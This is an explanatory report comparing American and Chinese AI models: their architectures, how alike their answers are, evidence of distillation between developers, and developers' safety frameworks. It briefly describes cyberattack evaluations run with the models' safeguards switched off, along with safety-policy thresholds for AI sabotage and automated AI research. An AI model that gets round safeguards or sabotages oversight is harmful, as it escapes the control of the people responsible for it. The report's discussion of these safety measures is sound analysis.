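The router can also come to favor a few experts, because an expert that is chosen often gets more training, improves, and is then chosen even more, while others learn little. Many developers add a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts each expert's score during training according to how many tokens that expert has been receiving. It also uses many small experts and keeps at least one "shared" expert active for every token, so that the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge.

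### DeepSeek's compressed attention

Attention takes a lot of computation in long texts. For each token, a transformer stores a key, which it uses to find that token later, and a value, which holds the information that later tokens can draw from it. The transformer normally compares each new token with all the stored keys, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total computation for attention.

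DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two ways to reduce this work, used in different layers of the same model. In compressed sparse attention, the model merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens into one, using a learned weighted average. A small network called an indexer then scores the merged entries for relevance to the current token with little computation, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones. In heavily compressed attention, the model merges much longer runs of tokens and attends to all the merged entries. Both kinds of layer also use uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens.

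*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 21 layers in which the indexer selects 512 entries, and 20 heavily compressed layers that merge every 128 tokens into one entry. For a text of a million tokens, each heavily compressed layer therefore reads about 7,800 entries. DeepSeek reports that at this length V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the storage that its predecessor V3.2 did.

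### The models side by side

The table lists recent Chinese models and American open-weight models. Parameters are in billions and training data in trillions of tokens. A dash does not mean the developer has kept the detail secret.

| Model | Total | Active | Active share | Attention | Data | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% | Compressed, two kinds | 33 | GRPO for separate specialists, then a merger |
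| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 | 16 writing, 8 reading | 2.9%, 1.4% | Compressed sparse | 45 | Reinforcement learning, then a merger |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% | Full | 15.5 | Reinforcement learning in real and simulated settings |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% | 69 linear layers, 24 full | – | – |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 40 | 5.4% | DeepSeek's sparse attention | 28.5 | Reinforcement learning on long tasks |
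| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 | 17 | 4.3% | Three linear layers to one full | – | – |
| MiniMax-M2 | 229 | 10 | 4.4% | Full | – | – |
| **United States** | | | | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 5.1 | 4.4% | Alternating local and full | – | Reinforcement learning |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 17 | 4.3% | Three local layers to one full | 22 | Reinforcement learning, then preference training |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | 55 | 10% | Mostly recurrent, a few full layers | – | – |
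| Muse Glimmer | 29.6 | 29.6 | 100% | Mixed | – | Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation |

DeepSeek gives its own figures in *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The 552 billion parameters given for V4.1-Flash exclude another 196 billion in a look-up memory. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, describes its Kimi models in *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3*. OpenAI publishes the sizes of its gpt-oss models.

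Some of the other figures come from third parties. Pan and colleagues list MiniMax-M2 and Meta's Llama 4, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the size of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Alibaba puts the sizes of its Qwen models in their names, so Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the full name given in *J-tau* (2026), has 17 billion active parameters. *CHERRY* (Kwon and Park, 2026) gives GLM-5.2 a total of 744 billion parameters, the same as its predecessor, Zhipu's GLM-5.

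Press figures need checking even for open models. Fortune (2025) reported that gpt-oss uses 12 of 64 experts and that OpenAI had kept its routing method private. Pan and colleagues list four of 128 experts for the larger model and four of 32 for the smaller, and anyone who downloads the models can inspect the router. OpenAI did keep most of the training data and recipe private.

The American and Chinese mixture-of-experts models use similarly small shares of their parameters to write each token. The share is about 3 to 5 percent for all of them except Nemotron 3 Ultra, and 4.4 percent for both gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, Interconnects' *gpt-oss* observed that its architecture followed the trends in other leading open models. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is dense, but so is Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, which Raschka compares it with in *Muse Glimmer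 30B Architecture Notes*. Developers in both countries often make small models dense, so size seems to explain this choice better than nationality does.

Several developers have also settled on full attention in about one layer in four. Alibaba does so in Qwen3.5, and *ArchSpace* (2026) reports the same ratio for Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Moonshot uses full attention in 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, or 26 percent, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes as close to the most common share among 2026 models.

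Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5 use full attention in the same proportion of layers but differ in the remaining layers. In Olmo 3, these read only the last 4,096 tokens. In Qwen3.5, they are "linear" layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of everything read so far and correct it as each token arrives.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), three teams reached the ratio independently, because using full attention in half the layers wastes memory and using it in one layer in eight harms recall. That would make the ratio a parallel invention, but the teams could read one another's papers, so their independence is hard to establish. MiniMax has not accepted the ratio. It used full attention in one layer in eight in its earlier models, then returned to using it in every layer in M2 because that was more reliable.

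### Likeness in answers and errors

Two models with similar designs can still give different answers, and very different designs can produce the same mistakes, so researchers have measured the similarity of models' answers separately from that of their designs. Counting how often two models agree is not enough, because two good models will often agree just by being right.

Goel and colleagues correct for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). In simplified form, their measure is

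similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two models of that accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each model answers 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right 64 percent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 1.3 percent of the time, for a total of 65.3 percent. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, their similarity is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42. The full measure also takes account of the probability that each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

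*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random errors on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

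In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues tested AI models on questions with no right answer. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most replies were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". They also compared the models' replies to many such requests by converting them into numerical representations of their meaning. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 had an average similarity of 0.82 with a model from Alibaba and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

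To test whether the rivalry makes models alike, a study would need to compare American–Chinese pairs of models with same-country pairs and with pairs that include a model from a third country, all at similar levels of ability. None of these studies set out to do that. DeepSeek-V3's two scores suggest that country of origin made little difference, but they cover only three models, all now old. Some of the similarity in errors may also come from the tests themselves. If a question is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong, good models will tend to make the same "mistake".

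An Economist article that the Hindustan Times carried in October 2026 reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. One would expect such a resemblance if Chinese developers trained their models on American models' answers. However, the web now contains a great deal of text written by American models, so a Chinese model could also pick up some of their habits without its developer intending it.

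### Why the models are alike

Shared publications explain much of the similarity in design, and citations often show how ideas spread. American and Canadian researchers proposed the mixture of experts in 1991, and Google researchers made it work in large language models in 2017. In 2024, DeepSeek published a version with many small experts and shared experts. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) credits DeepSeek with a direction that developers worldwide then explored. DeepSeek deserves that credit for its refinements, but the basic idea came from the earlier research.

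American and Chinese AI developers have adopted attention methods from each other. Researchers at MIT and NVIDIA developed Gated DeltaNet, the linear attention layers used in Qwen3.5. Moonshot developed a variant for its Kimi models, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) tests that variant in a model built like NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. DeepSeek credits OpenAI and an earlier academic paper for a technique that lets part of the attention mechanism ignore all of the input when none of it is relevant. DeepSeek also uses Muon, a training algorithm that the American programmer Keller Jordan introduced and Moonshot adapted for large models.

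Training recipes have converged too. DeepSeek trains specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then merges them by on-policy distillation, in which one model generates answers and is trained on the specialists' assessment of each token. All of these models are DeepSeek's own. According to Verdict, Meta combined supervised fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning for Muse Glimmer. DeepSeek describes this sequence as standard and claims no new training algorithm for V4.1-Flash, attributing the progress after pretraining to better data and more practice tasks.

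These exchanges are emulation, since engineers deliberately adopted other people's methods, but rivalry between states isn't needed to explain them. For example, *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, that uses an attention method DeepSeek invented. The South Korean government funded the project to give the country its own model, so some kind of competition was involved. But South Korea is an American ally, and its engineers borrowed the Chinese design because it was published and suited a small budget.

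Chinese developers have also copied one another. Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention and, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), had every four sparse-attention layers share one indexer in GLM-5.2. DeepSeek also reuses selections across layers in V4.1-Flash. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a Qwen3.5 model that sends each token to eight of 256 experts and one shared expert, as DeepSeek-V3 did in 2024.

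Using the same chips tends to make American and Chinese designs more alike. Most large models in both countries have run on NVIDIA processors, which do some kinds of arithmetic much faster than others. OpenAI and Moonshot both store much of their open models in MXFP4, a compact number format that several American chip and software companies agreed on in 2023. Both wanted to save memory on the same kind of machine, so neither had to imitate the other.

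Shared benchmarks have a similar effect on what developers train their models to do. Moonshot compares Kimi K3 with American models on dozens of tests of coding, research and office work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Moonshot reports scores of 88.3 for Kimi K3, 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can see their rivals' results, as players in the Berlin experiment could, and have a strong incentive to train for whatever raises their scores.

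Training on a rival's outputs can explain similar answers but hardly similar architectures, because a model's answers do not reveal how many experts it has. Publication is the obvious way for architectural ideas to spread. Copying is one plausible cause of similar answers among several, and the comparisons above cannot separate its effect from that of shared web text and shared tests.

### The differences that remain

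American export controls have made advanced chips scarcer in China, and Chinese developers have put unusual effort into using other chips. Zhipu adapted *GLM-5* (2026) to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend. DeepSeek tested part of its V4 software on both NVIDIA and Ascend processors. Moonshot ran some of its Kimi K3 evaluations on the H20, a weaker NVIDIA chip designed for the Chinese market.

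Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one on them, but Chinese companies are attempting both. People's Daily reports that in June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese chips. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that Alibaba's chief executive said in November that the company was already training its next Qwen model on its own chips, though it had not disclosed the scale or performance. The same article attributes the limits that DeepSeek placed on free users that month to a shortage of chips and data centres.

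Chinese developers have less computing power to spare than American ones, which probably helps explain why DeepSeek has gone further than most in compressing attention. It cannot be the whole explanation, because American developers also pay for memory and computation, and they use local or recurrent layers to save both.

Chinese open-weight models are also much larger. Kimi K3 has five times as many parameters as Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest American model in the table. But total size is a poor guide to ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, nearly the same score as Kimi K2.5, an older model with 1 trillion.

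Open release used to be the clearest difference. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) contrasts China's openness with the "closed" path of Western companies, and cites data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads during one year. Xinhua is a state news agency promoting a national achievement, but Chinese companies do release model weights. Moonshot, for example, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

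American and Chinese companies now differ less in how openly they release their models. OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, and Meta used a more permissive licence for Muse Glimmer than for any of its earlier open models. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that it would open one of its top "Max" models for the first time. Three months later, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, it previewed Qwen4-Max by subscription only, without disclosing its size, its scores or any plan to open it. These companies changed course while their governments stayed the same, so commercial position seems to affect openness more than regime type does. A company that is behind gains users by giving its model away, but one with a strong product has more to lose from doing so.

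### The capability gap

Researchers usually express the gap as the number of months between an American model reaching a given level and a Chinese model doing so. Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek put its V4-Pro model three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. In October 2026, The Economist gave the same range for Chinese AI in general. These estimates concern released models, and developers may have stronger unreleased ones.

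The size of the gap depends heavily on how the models are tested. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, OhmyNews reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3 without tools and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.8. When both could search the web and run code, DeepSeek's model scored 63.9 and Anthropic's scored 63.6. DeepSeek's model seems able to look up or calculate many of the answers it misses without tools.

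Chinese models compare less well with American ones on tests of long, practical tasks. DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash can complete more than 95 percent of real-world tasks. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published results on difficult professional work in fields such as finance, law and cybersecurity. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12 percent of these tasks, DeepSeek's model 5.4 percent and GLM-5.3 2.7 percent. The two sets of tasks differ, but the independent results show a gap between the American and Chinese models that DeepSeek's figure does not.

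The gap also looks wide in cyberattack tests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a simulated attack in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance.

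Developers' comparisons tend to favour their own models, often through the choice of tests and software. In several coding tests, Moonshot ran Kimi K3 with its own agent program and other companies' models with different ones. It also discloses that 35 percent of Claude Fable 5's tasks in one test went to a fallback, which may have lowered that model's score. When Tencent announced its Hy4 model in November, however, it conceded that Hy4 was still well behind the leading closed models.

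## Evidence of copying between American and Chinese AI developers

Similarities between models cannot show whether Chinese developers trained theirs on American models' answers, but more direct evidence exists. During 2026, American companies published counts of suspicious requests, journalists collected Chinese research papers describing the practice, and the Chinese government issued several replies. Nearly everyone who supplied this evidence has a stake in how others interpret it.

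### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer puts many questions to the teacher, keeps the good answers and trains the student to reproduce them token by token. The training penalty at each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is 1.61 if that probability was 0.2 and 0.22 if it was 0.8, so reducing it makes the student answer more like the teacher. A developer that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other possible tokens, but an outsider normally sees only the text.

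Answers that include the teacher model's working are especially useful. Reinforcement learning typically gives a model one score for a whole attempt at a problem, while a worked solution lets it learn from each step. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on methods related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. They also pay mathematicians and other experts to write out solutions. Mint explains that distilling lets a company collect the results without repeating the trial and error, which helps most if it is short of chips.

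Training on a stronger model's output can greatly improve a small model. DeepSeek reported that after it trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The stronger model was also Chinese, so this result is not evidence that anyone copied an American model. The result covers only mathematics, and the small model remained much weaker than a leading model.

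### What American companies disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting answers from its Claude models without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

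The second disclosure, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September. It named seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
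| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover periods too different for a good ranking of the companies. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The totals also count exchanges rather than training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba's staff also used Claude as an assistant in their own research.

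Anthropic also claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude. It says it counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days, and that Moonshot presented Claude's answers to customers as those of its own model, Kimi. If this is true, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service may sometimes have been testing Claude, which would make the two models seem more alike than they are. Tests on downloaded copies of Kimi would not have this problem.

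Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells the models that it accuses others of copying and supports export controls on chips. Rapid Chinese progress is the most obvious evidence against those controls, but Anthropic argued in February that it does not show they have failed, because the progress depends in significant part on distillation, which itself needs advanced chips. Anthropic also objects to others using its work without permission, though it has faced a similar accusation itself. Fortune reports that in 2025 it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

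Anthropic's new defences may reduce its revenue by 5 to 7 percent, a loss it would be unlikely to accept if the requests were imaginary, so the large volume of requests seems well established. Anthropic says the defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Outsiders have less reason to be sure which company sent the requests, because Anthropic has not published its logs. The least certain claim is that Alibaba used the answers to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models, because Anthropic can observe what reaches its own servers much better than what another company does with the answers.

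SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) likewise describes Anthropic's earlier figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. SCSP, an American think tank, wants to protect the country's lead in AI, so this caution runs against its interest and deserves some weight.

OpenAI's accusations are less detailed. In a memo of 12 February to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which TechInformed quotes, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American companies. The committee exists to scrutinise China, and OpenAI had made a similar accusation a year earlier, after DeepSeek's R1 model embarrassed it. OpenAI later said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), OpenAI linked part of that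 effort to people associated with Moonshot, a weaker claim than accusing the company itself.

Google DeepMind reported "intellectual-property theft" of its models in February without naming a culprit. Its statement is evidence that distillation attempts were growing, but not that Chinese companies were behind them. Three American security agencies accused Chinese companies in a joint advisory on 8 September, but the advisory may not be independent confirmation, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

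### What Chinese researchers published

Chinese researchers' papers are better evidence than their rivals' accusations, since the researchers had no obvious reason to claim falsely that they relied on American models. In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, and company and government documents, which The Straits Times ran under the title *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

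In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents on programming problems.

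These papers show that Chinese developers, including Alibaba, have trained models on answers from American models. They do not confirm Anthropic's much larger figures, since one project used 10,750 examples, compared with 151 million exchanges. The projects also disclosed their methods. They could still have broken OpenAI's terms, which restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions.

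Reuters found no government document instructing companies to distil American models. In January, eight Chinese agencies issued a policy package that supports distillation for industrial uses, mainly so that factories can run smaller and cheaper models. The Chinese state has therefore encouraged the technique while letting developers choose which models to distil.

### The Chinese replies and the November summit

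China's Ministry of Commerce first responded in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry rejects the accusation as baseless and asserts that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also points out that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones. But a short interval is consistent with either distillation or independent development, especially if a distiller can switch to a new American model within a day, as Anthropic says MiniMax did.

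On 1 August *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's magazine on political theory, defended distillation in more general terms. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, the article called it a legitimate technique that keeps AI development open to the whole world, and accused the United States of "hegemonic behaviour" for calling it theft. *Qiushi* reliably reflects the party's position, but it is weak evidence of what any company did.

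The ministry replied at greater length to the security agencies' advisory. Its statement of 9 September, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry also denied distillation on an "industrial scale". That denial is compatible with defending the method, but the two positions leave open how much distillation Chinese companies do. Moonshot has been more specific, denying that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and crediting changes to the model's architecture.

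Chinese officials were more flexible in private. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting where conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property but promised nothing concrete, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, which suggests they do not regard the practice as entirely normal.

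Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, but neither government announced an agreement on distillation. Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The same day, an American rule took effect limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Guidance issued on 1 December gave some operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

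### American use of Chinese models

The ministry was right that American developers also learn from Chinese models. NVIDIA has openly trained some of its Nemotron models on answers from DeepSeek's R1, and the Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 with a modified form of GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

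Other American companies skip the training and build directly on a Chinese model. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers were doing so by July. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. The practice is common enough that the administration is considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose it, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

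Americans mostly have permission for this borrowing, because Chinese developers publish their models for others to use. Permission is important in law, but it does not affect whether an act counts as emulation. It matters more for the theory that the American borrowers are mainly start-ups and developers of open models who want something cheap and good. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trains its best models on the answers of Chinese models, and they would have little reason to, because their own models are stronger.

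### Whether copying keeps the follower behind

Distillation also has critics within China. In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI research team, Seed, that it would not distil other companies' models, even though this would put it further behind for a time. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation "will, at best, allow us to continually close the gap". TechNode (2026) notes that the reported statement concerned Seed and was not a ban on all forms of distillation across ByteDance. The company had already banned the distillation of closed models in 2023, after distilling OpenAI's products.

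Zhang may have had other motives. The Information, an American technology publication, reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. ByteDance's large revenues from other businesses also allow it to offer a weaker model for a while, whereas a start-up that sells only AI might not survive doing so.

Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, had made a similar point in a July 2024 interview, saying that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower". Two years later, Anthropic accused his company of collecting more than 12 million exchanges in two weeks. Liang may have changed his mind, or he may have seen no contradiction between copying what others already know and doing original research on the rest. DeepSeek has at least done original research on attention while others accused it of copying.

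Whether copying keeps the follower behind depends on what it does next. Soviet chip-makers fell behind partly because they copied instead of learning to design and manufacture chips themselves. Japan ordered major warships from British yards from the 1870s until 1910, and by 1920 its own designs were among the best in the world. A developer can use a distilled model as a starting point for its own reinforcement learning, much as Japan's designers built on British ships. But Chinese researchers quoted in the Hindustan Times suspect that companies accustomed to distilling will lack the infrastructure they would need if AI systems began to build their own successors.

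Estimates of how much distillation helps Chinese developers vary. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models, commonly put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. By that estimate, distillation saves Chinese developers several months, which is valuable but far from making them completely dependent on American models.

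The new American defences offer a rough test of how much Chinese developers rely on copying. Zhipu missed its planned November release date for GLM-5.5, its flagship model. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Moonshot's work had also slowed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, in line with Khan's estimate.

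The test is imperfect because the restrictions on overseas chips began at almost the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the two measures should slow different things. Losing answers from American models should hurt the training that follows pretraining and delay updates to existing models, while losing chips should delay new flagships, which need long pretraining runs. So far, the flagship is late, but Moonshot released an update, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, and Zhipu released GLM-5.4 late that month. This fits a shortage of chips somewhat better than a shortage of American answers, although both companies may have collected the data for their updates before the defences improved.

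### Whether a slower American frontier would slow China

Some experts compare China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat. The skier can briefly go faster than the boat but cannot overtake it, and slows down when the boat does. If the comparison is right, American companies could slow down to make AI safer without losing the lead to China. The Trump administration has been reluctant to slow AI development largely because it fears that China would take the lead.

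In a hypothetical case, Chinese developers are five months behind American developers and can match the normal American pace as long as they have something to copy. If American developers slow to half that pace, Chinese developers will catch up after ten months and have nothing left to copy. They will then overtake if their own pace is more than half the normal American one, and otherwise stay level. The most important question is therefore how fast Chinese developers can advance without copying. Comparing them to a skier, who has no engine, assumes that they cannot advance on their own.

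Khan's estimate gives some reason to doubt that assumption. If Chinese developers would stay perhaps a year behind without distillation, they would be advancing as fast as the Americans. But they would still be learning from American papers and products, which would appear more slowly if American research slowed. For example, a source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek might have gone into self-driving cars if ChatGPT's success in 2022 had not persuaded Liang that language models were a good bet.

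The argument also conflates developing models with releasing them. Distillers can learn only from models they can use, so American companies that paused research but kept releasing finished models would still help China advance. If they continued research but withheld their models, China might slow down, but there would be no gain in safety.

American companies are weakening the argument by trying to stop distillation. A slowdown is safest for the leader when the follower depends on copying, and effective defences would force Chinese developers to do what Zhang has already asked of his own team. The chip restrictions may slow China whatever American developers do, but the safety of a slower frontier would then depend on those restrictions, which Washington would have to keep enforcing.

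### Commercial and security motives

Most of the evidence suggests that Chinese companies distil for commercial reasons. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some developers distilled because chips and good data were scarce, and "just to be fast" amid fierce competition. Their closest competitors are often other Chinese companies, which want the same customers. ByteDance and Alibaba operate under the same government and appear to have chosen differently, so regime type cannot explain the choice.

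A security motive is easier to find among military researchers. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes allegations that researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology distilled an American image-processing model into a version small enough for drones, to help the drones navigate and aim. The alleged project is close to the emulation Waltz described, since an arm of the state adapts a rival's technology for war, but it is far more modest than an attempt to reproduce a leading language model.

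Waltz compared states to firms, so his theory is consistent with firms copying successful competitors, and selection may even work better among AI start-ups than among states. But if companies copy the best products to win customers, developers in allied countries have the same motive as Chinese developers to copy American models. Copying between American and Chinese companies would then be evidence about markets, and would show little about what states do when they fear each other.

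Rivalry between the two states still affects what the companies do. American export controls made chips scarce in China, which made distillation more attractive. The Chinese government has publicly defended the practice rather than discouraging it. The American government treats it as a threat to national security, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions in July. Security competition has therefore changed the risks and benefits of copying for companies that mostly have other reasons to do it. To show that the rivalry itself causes the copying, a researcher would need to find Chinese companies distilling American models when it was unprofitable or at the state's request. Nobody has yet published such a case.

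## Safety rules and risk-taking at American and Chinese AI developers

Rival developers, like armies racing to mobilise, can come to accept similar risks without copying each other. Their published safety rules are the easiest evidence to compare, but a rule is weak evidence until a developer has to give something up to follow it. That began to happen in 2026, when AI models became good enough at breaking into computers that American and Chinese developers had to decide whether to withhold them.

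### What the written rules require

A safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a developer will test its models for and what the developer will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards had made the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

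The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

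The policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and ability to sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. A model would cross the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if automation doubled the rate of AI progress. Doubling the rate is a demanding test, since if developers normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year, they would have to achieve two years of gains in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

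Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures match theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to emulate a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, though this effort need not include a delay.

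These commitments do not cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then. The American blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic now publishes more about its risks, including a report every three to six months, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the safety goals in its new roadmap are not hard commitments.

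OpenAI's safety rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), depend partly on what competitors do. They cover AI capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise.

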